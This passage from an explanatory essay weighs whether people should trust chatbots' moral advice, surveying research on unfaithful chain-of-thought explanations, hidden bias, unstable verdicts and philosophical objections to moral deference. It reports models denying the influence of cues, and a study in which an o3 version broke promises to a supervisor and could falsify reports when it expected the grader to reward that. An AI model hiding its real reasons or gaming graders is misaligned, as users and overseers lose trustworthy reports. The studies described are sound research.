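| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the visible answer would therefore have found no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of cases. The share of cases in which only the chain of thought mentioned the hint ranged from 19.6 to 94.7 per cent across models.

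Searching for keywords is crude. Words such as "source" or "pattern" can turn up by chance in a long chain of thought, and a model may sometimes have reached the wrong answer without the hint. But other experiments support the same conclusion. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer only about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only about 39 per cent.

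Moral choices show a similar problem. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old ones. They then added a short cue in favour of one group, such as a statement that the user would prefer to save the young. The cues shifted the models' choices by 15 percentage points on average, while simply repeating the question shifted them by about 1 point.

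Some cues backfired and made the model favour the other group. The researchers asked the model about a sample of these cases and similar ones from a test of social bias. In 78 per cent of them, it identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference. The effect is visible only across many choices, so any one of these denials could be true, but they can't all be true.

An explanation can sound reasonable and still omit a factor that changed the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applications 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence indicated that the applicant belonged to a minority religion. Where the decision changed, only 12.4 per cent of the responses cited religion as a factor. In two applications with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debts as a decisive problem in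 one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

An AI's stated reasons are therefore misleading if people take them as a record of how it reached its verdict. Marta's chatbot may have sided with her brother-in-law because of how she worded her message, and it could still have written the same paragraph about his savings. She can still judge that paragraph as an argument, whatever caused the chatbot to write it.

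### Sounding wise

Nearly all language models can sound principled when discussing a moral dilemma. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six dilemmas. They had another model assign each answer to one of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal ethical principles. The top two stages accounted for 86 per cent of the models' answers, compared with about 20 per cent of typical human ones. Even the smallest model's answers averaged 5.17.

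Kasat and colleagues suggest that the models learned the language of mature moral reasoning in training, without the development that normally underlies it. Part of their evidence is that some models gave high-stage arguments for lower-stage choices. This evidence is questionable because Kohlberg's stages classify people's reasons, and people can defend the same choice with reasons from different stages.

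If small and large models all sound principled, then sounding principled is only weak evidence of competence, though it isn't evidence of incompetence either. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) concludes that models have substantial moral knowledge, and that even some smaller ones reason well under better test conditions.

### Agreement

A chatbot's agreement means more if it doesn't know what the other person thinks. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), three people judged each of 500 short moral cases, and several models judged the same cases separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority's verdict 88 or 89 per cent of the time.

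For some of the cases, people and models also chose their reasons from a list. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of reasons both chose by the number either chose. Suppose a person condemns an action because it broke a promise and caused harm, while a model condemns it because it caused harm and was disrespectful. They share one reason out of three, so the overlap is 1/3, or about 0.33.

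For everyday wrongs, the average overlap in reasons was 0.35 between people and models and 0.69 among the three leading models. Machidon and colleagues conclude that agreement on verdicts can be misleadingly reassuring. But people's reasons overlapped with each other's by only 0.42, so the models were not much further from people than people were from one another. The 0.35 average also includes some weaker models.

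Agreement of this kind helps predict what a model will say in similar, fairly ordinary cases. It is weaker evidence of shared values, which matter most when a case is unusual. Marta's chatbot may not even have passed this test, because the way she told the story could have given away her opinion.

### Consistency

Language models can change their moral verdicts when only the wording changes. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 posts from r/AmITheAsshole and asked who was at fault. They had a fifth model rewrite the posts while keeping the conflict the same, and varied the instructions. The table shows how often the verdict differed from the original. The last three rows come from a smaller sample of 100 posts.

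| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the model judged the same post again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A remark that cast the writer in a better or worse light | 10.8% |
| The point of view, such as retelling the story in the third person | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| The instructions moved to another part of the prompt | 22.5% |
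| The model received only the post, with no instructions | 55.0% |

Trivial edits changed the verdicts no more than asking again did, but changing the point of view altered about a quarter of them. The verdicts changed most when the models received no instructions. Their replies became more supportive and practical, and about a fifth contained no verdict. In a larger sample, the share that blamed only the writer fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent. People usually consult chatbots informally like this, so the sterner judgements in structured tests may not reflect the replies they will get. Another model inferred the verdicts from these free-form replies, so the exact figures are less certain.

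The changes did not always favour the writer. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea with caffeine, which tended to make her anxious, and asked whether he was in the wrong. Three of the four models initially blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models switched to blaming him. A human reader might do the same, because his certainty suggests that he hasn't considered her side.

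Human moral judgements also change with the wording and order of a question. According to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), it is still unclear whether these effects are larger in models than in people. The results therefore don't show that Marta's friends would give steadier advice.

They do show that she would learn little by asking the chatbot the same question twice. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict three times in a row for 96.1 per cent of the posts, but changed 17.2 per cent of its verdicts when the point of view changed. Retelling the story in the third person would be a better test. If the verdict changes, she should treat the case as a close call, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that most changes occurred in ambiguous cases. Verdicts that blamed the other person changed only 8.9 per cent of the time.

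Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning, but consistency is weak evidence that the advice is good, because a system can be consistently wrong. A system with a stable prejudice would pass most of these tests. To find the prejudice, researchers have to change the detail that triggers it. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) tested 27 versions of each of 550 sentences, differing only in gender and pronouns, and found that these details affected whether models judged the sentences as fair.

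### Apparent goodwill

A chatbot can behave well because its training gave it the aims its developers intended, or because it has learned what earns a high score. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the responses a model tries, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. As long as the grader rewards the right things, a model that does what its developers want and one that does whatever the grader rewards will behave identically.

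In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For some copies, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who insist on honesty. For others, they described the reverse. The researchers wanted to change what the model believed about the grader without telling it during the test, when it might suspect a trick.

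The model then did a coding task in which it promised a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It had to choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. The table shows how often an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise. Both came from the same training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
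|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it had learned about the grader. It had broken the promise about 87 per cent of the time even before training on the documents, so the striking change was its improvement when the grader seemed to reward honesty. Anyone who saw only that improved behaviour might have thought it had integrity.

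Højmark and colleagues found a similar difference in another task, where the model could falsify reports. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents set users against company leaders instead, the results changed much less during training. The researchers also tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified that party.

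The study shows that good behaviour can depend on what a system expects to earn a reward. But it tested unfinished versions of o3 on coding tasks, so it doesn't show that any released chatbot is only pretending to care about its users. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies, so we would expect a chatbot to use kind words whether it reliably serves users' interests or has only learned to please them. Apparent goodwill is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot reliably serves users' interests, and it misleads people who infer from it that the system would behave as well under different incentives.

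Marta would learn more from a case where the answer that would please her differs from the one that would help her, such as when she badly wants to hear that she can stay silent. Even that test could fail if the system recognises it as a test. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that chose what users wanted because it reasoned that graders would reward this.

### The case against moral deference

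Even if a chatbot passed all these tests, many philosophers would object to adopting its moral views just because it holds them. One version of their argument, associated with Alison Hills, can be set out in three premises:

1. It matters that people understand why an action is right or wrong, as well as whether it is.
2. Someone who defers to an advisor learns whether an action is right or wrong, but does not thereby come to understand why.
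3. A way of forming moral views that does not provide this understanding is a poor one.

The conclusion is that moral deference is a poor way to form moral views, but views formed this way can still be true. Marta could defer to the chatbot and be right to tell her brother-in-law.

Understanding matters partly because it helps people with new cases. Suppose Marta understands that she should tell her brother-in-law because he is about to take a risk he would refuse if he knew the facts. She can then work out that a secret about her sister's old boyfriends would be different. If she knows only that the chatbot said "tell him", she has to ask again next time. She also couldn't explain her decision to her sister, who would surely want a better reason than the chatbot's advice.

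People often defer to others on non-moral subjects. Landes and colleagues give the example of believing a physicist who says that there are more than four phases of matter. Few of us could check this, but we generally don't mind taking the physicist's word for it. It seems odd, though, to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend or a priest says so. Landes and colleagues also cite experiments in which ordinary people found it problematic to rely entirely on someone else's moral advice. One possible reason is that we expect people to act on their moral views and answer for them, which is hard to do when they have simply adopted someone else's view.

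Other philosophers object that people who defer contribute less to their moral community, or that a virtuous person wouldn't defer. Landes and colleagues argue that deferring to language models is especially inappropriate because they produce likely sequences of words without any concern for truth. This objection is weaker than the one about understanding. A thermometer has no concern for truth either, but we can sensibly rely on it if it is accurate. We need to know how reliable the model is, and its lack of concern for truth doesn't settle that.

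The first reply to the argument is that deference can be partial. If Marta also thinks about the reasons, her understanding can grow even though she gives some weight to the chatbot's verdict itself. This reply works only if people do think about the reasons. If they only check that the advice "seems good enough", as Landes and colleagues suspect, partial deference may leave them with little more understanding than full deference would.

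Another reply appeals to the division of labour, since nobody has time to work out every moral question alone. A nurse may follow rules for allocating intensive care beds that an ethics committee spent months discussing, and patients might be worse off if each nurse started from scratch. The committee understands the reasons for the rules even if the nurse does not. The nurse can ask it to justify a rule, and its members can change the rule if they turn out to be wrong. It is less clear who could justify or correct a chatbot's private answer to a question that nobody at the company has considered.

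A third reply is that some advisors are more reliable. Landes and colleagues note that supporters of artificial moral advisors often emphasise better decisions, and so favour deferring to an advisor with better moral judgement. This reply is most persuasive when a mistake would harm other people. Suppose Marta has always resented her brother-in-law and knows that this distorts her judgement. If she rejects better advice to work things out for herself, he could lose his savings.

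This is a good objection to the third premise, at least as a general rule, because understanding is not the only thing that matters. But it justifies deferring only to an advisor that is more reliable, and Marta needs some way of knowing whether the chatbot is. Its fluent reasons, principled tone and kind manner don't show this. She has better grounds for relying on it about facts she can check, such as whether mortgage lenders ask about debts, and that isn't moral deference.

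### Trustworthy rather than trusted

If the cues that raise trust are such weak evidence that a system is trustworthy, raising trust is a doubtful goal. *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted* (Zanotti, 2025) argues that AI ethics should not focus on people's actual trust or make it the aim of responsible design, partly because trust depends on many contextual and non-rational factors that may have little to do with how trustworthy a system is.

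Everett and colleagues also think it is more important for AI to be trustworthy than trusted. They cite research in which people trusted AI too much when making risky financial decisions and when distinguishing enemy combatants from civilians. They recommend calibrated trust, which means trusting a system only as far as it deserves for a particular task. Marta might reasonably trust her chatbot to list considerations she has missed, but not to decide how much her promise matters.

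Trust still has some value on this view, since a trustworthy advisor that nobody consults does no good. But companies can pursue trust without making their systems trustworthy. Everett and colleagues warn that developers could misuse "trustworthy AI" labels to win unwarranted trust, much as firms exaggerate how green their products are. Developers could use research on what makes people trust AI for the same purpose.

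Calibration is also harder for moral advice than for medical diagnosis, because there is often no agreed answer to measure the advisor against. And calibration doesn't resolve the objection about understanding. Everett and colleagues note the worry that even well-placed trust in AI could leave a society technologically advanced but ethically deskilled.

### Building an AI that acts on its reasons

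Another approach is to make the cue more reliable by building a system whose moral reasons actually produce its decisions. Dargasz (2025) describes a prototype in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis at Saarland University.

The prototype is a simulated agent that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People may be standing on the bridge, and some fall into the water, where they will drown unless the agent rescues them. A separate reasoning unit contains rules that link facts to obligations:

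- If someone is on the bridge, do not push them off.
- If someone is in the water, rescue them.

Each rule holds unless a more important one overrides it, and the unit can learn which rules take priority. Once the unit has worked out the agent's obligations, other components make the agent comply, for example by blocking moves that would push someone off the bridge.

The agent learns its rules from a "moral judge", which could be a group of people with a stake in the system. Suppose the agent has no rule about drowning and continues its delivery while someone is in the water. The judge tells the agent it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the reasoning unit adds the rule. If the agent later stops for a drowning person, "someone was in the water" is a faithful explanation, because that fact triggered the rule that made it stop.

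Dargasz reports that the prototype learned such reasons from feedback and acted on the obligations it derived from them. This shows that the design can work in a small simulated world, but not that the reasons are good, since they depend on the judge, which in the experiments was a simple rule-based program. The thesis also discusses the concern that the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities.

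A faithful explanation may not make people trust the agent more. Dargasz suggests that an agent that ranks rescuing people above not pushing anyone, and so pushes someone off the bridge to save a drowning person, would arguably be reasoning soundly. But many people distrust a human who would push a stranger off a bridge to save five, and they may distrust this agent too. An honest account of the agent's priorities would at least let them base their distrust on those priorities.

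The largest gap is between the bridge example and a conversation. The prototype works with a few predefined facts, such as whether someone is in the water. Marta's advisor would first have to extract the relevant facts from her message, including whether her sister's request amounted to a promise and how serious the debts are. If a language model did this, the way she told the story could still change the result, even if every later step followed explicit reasons.
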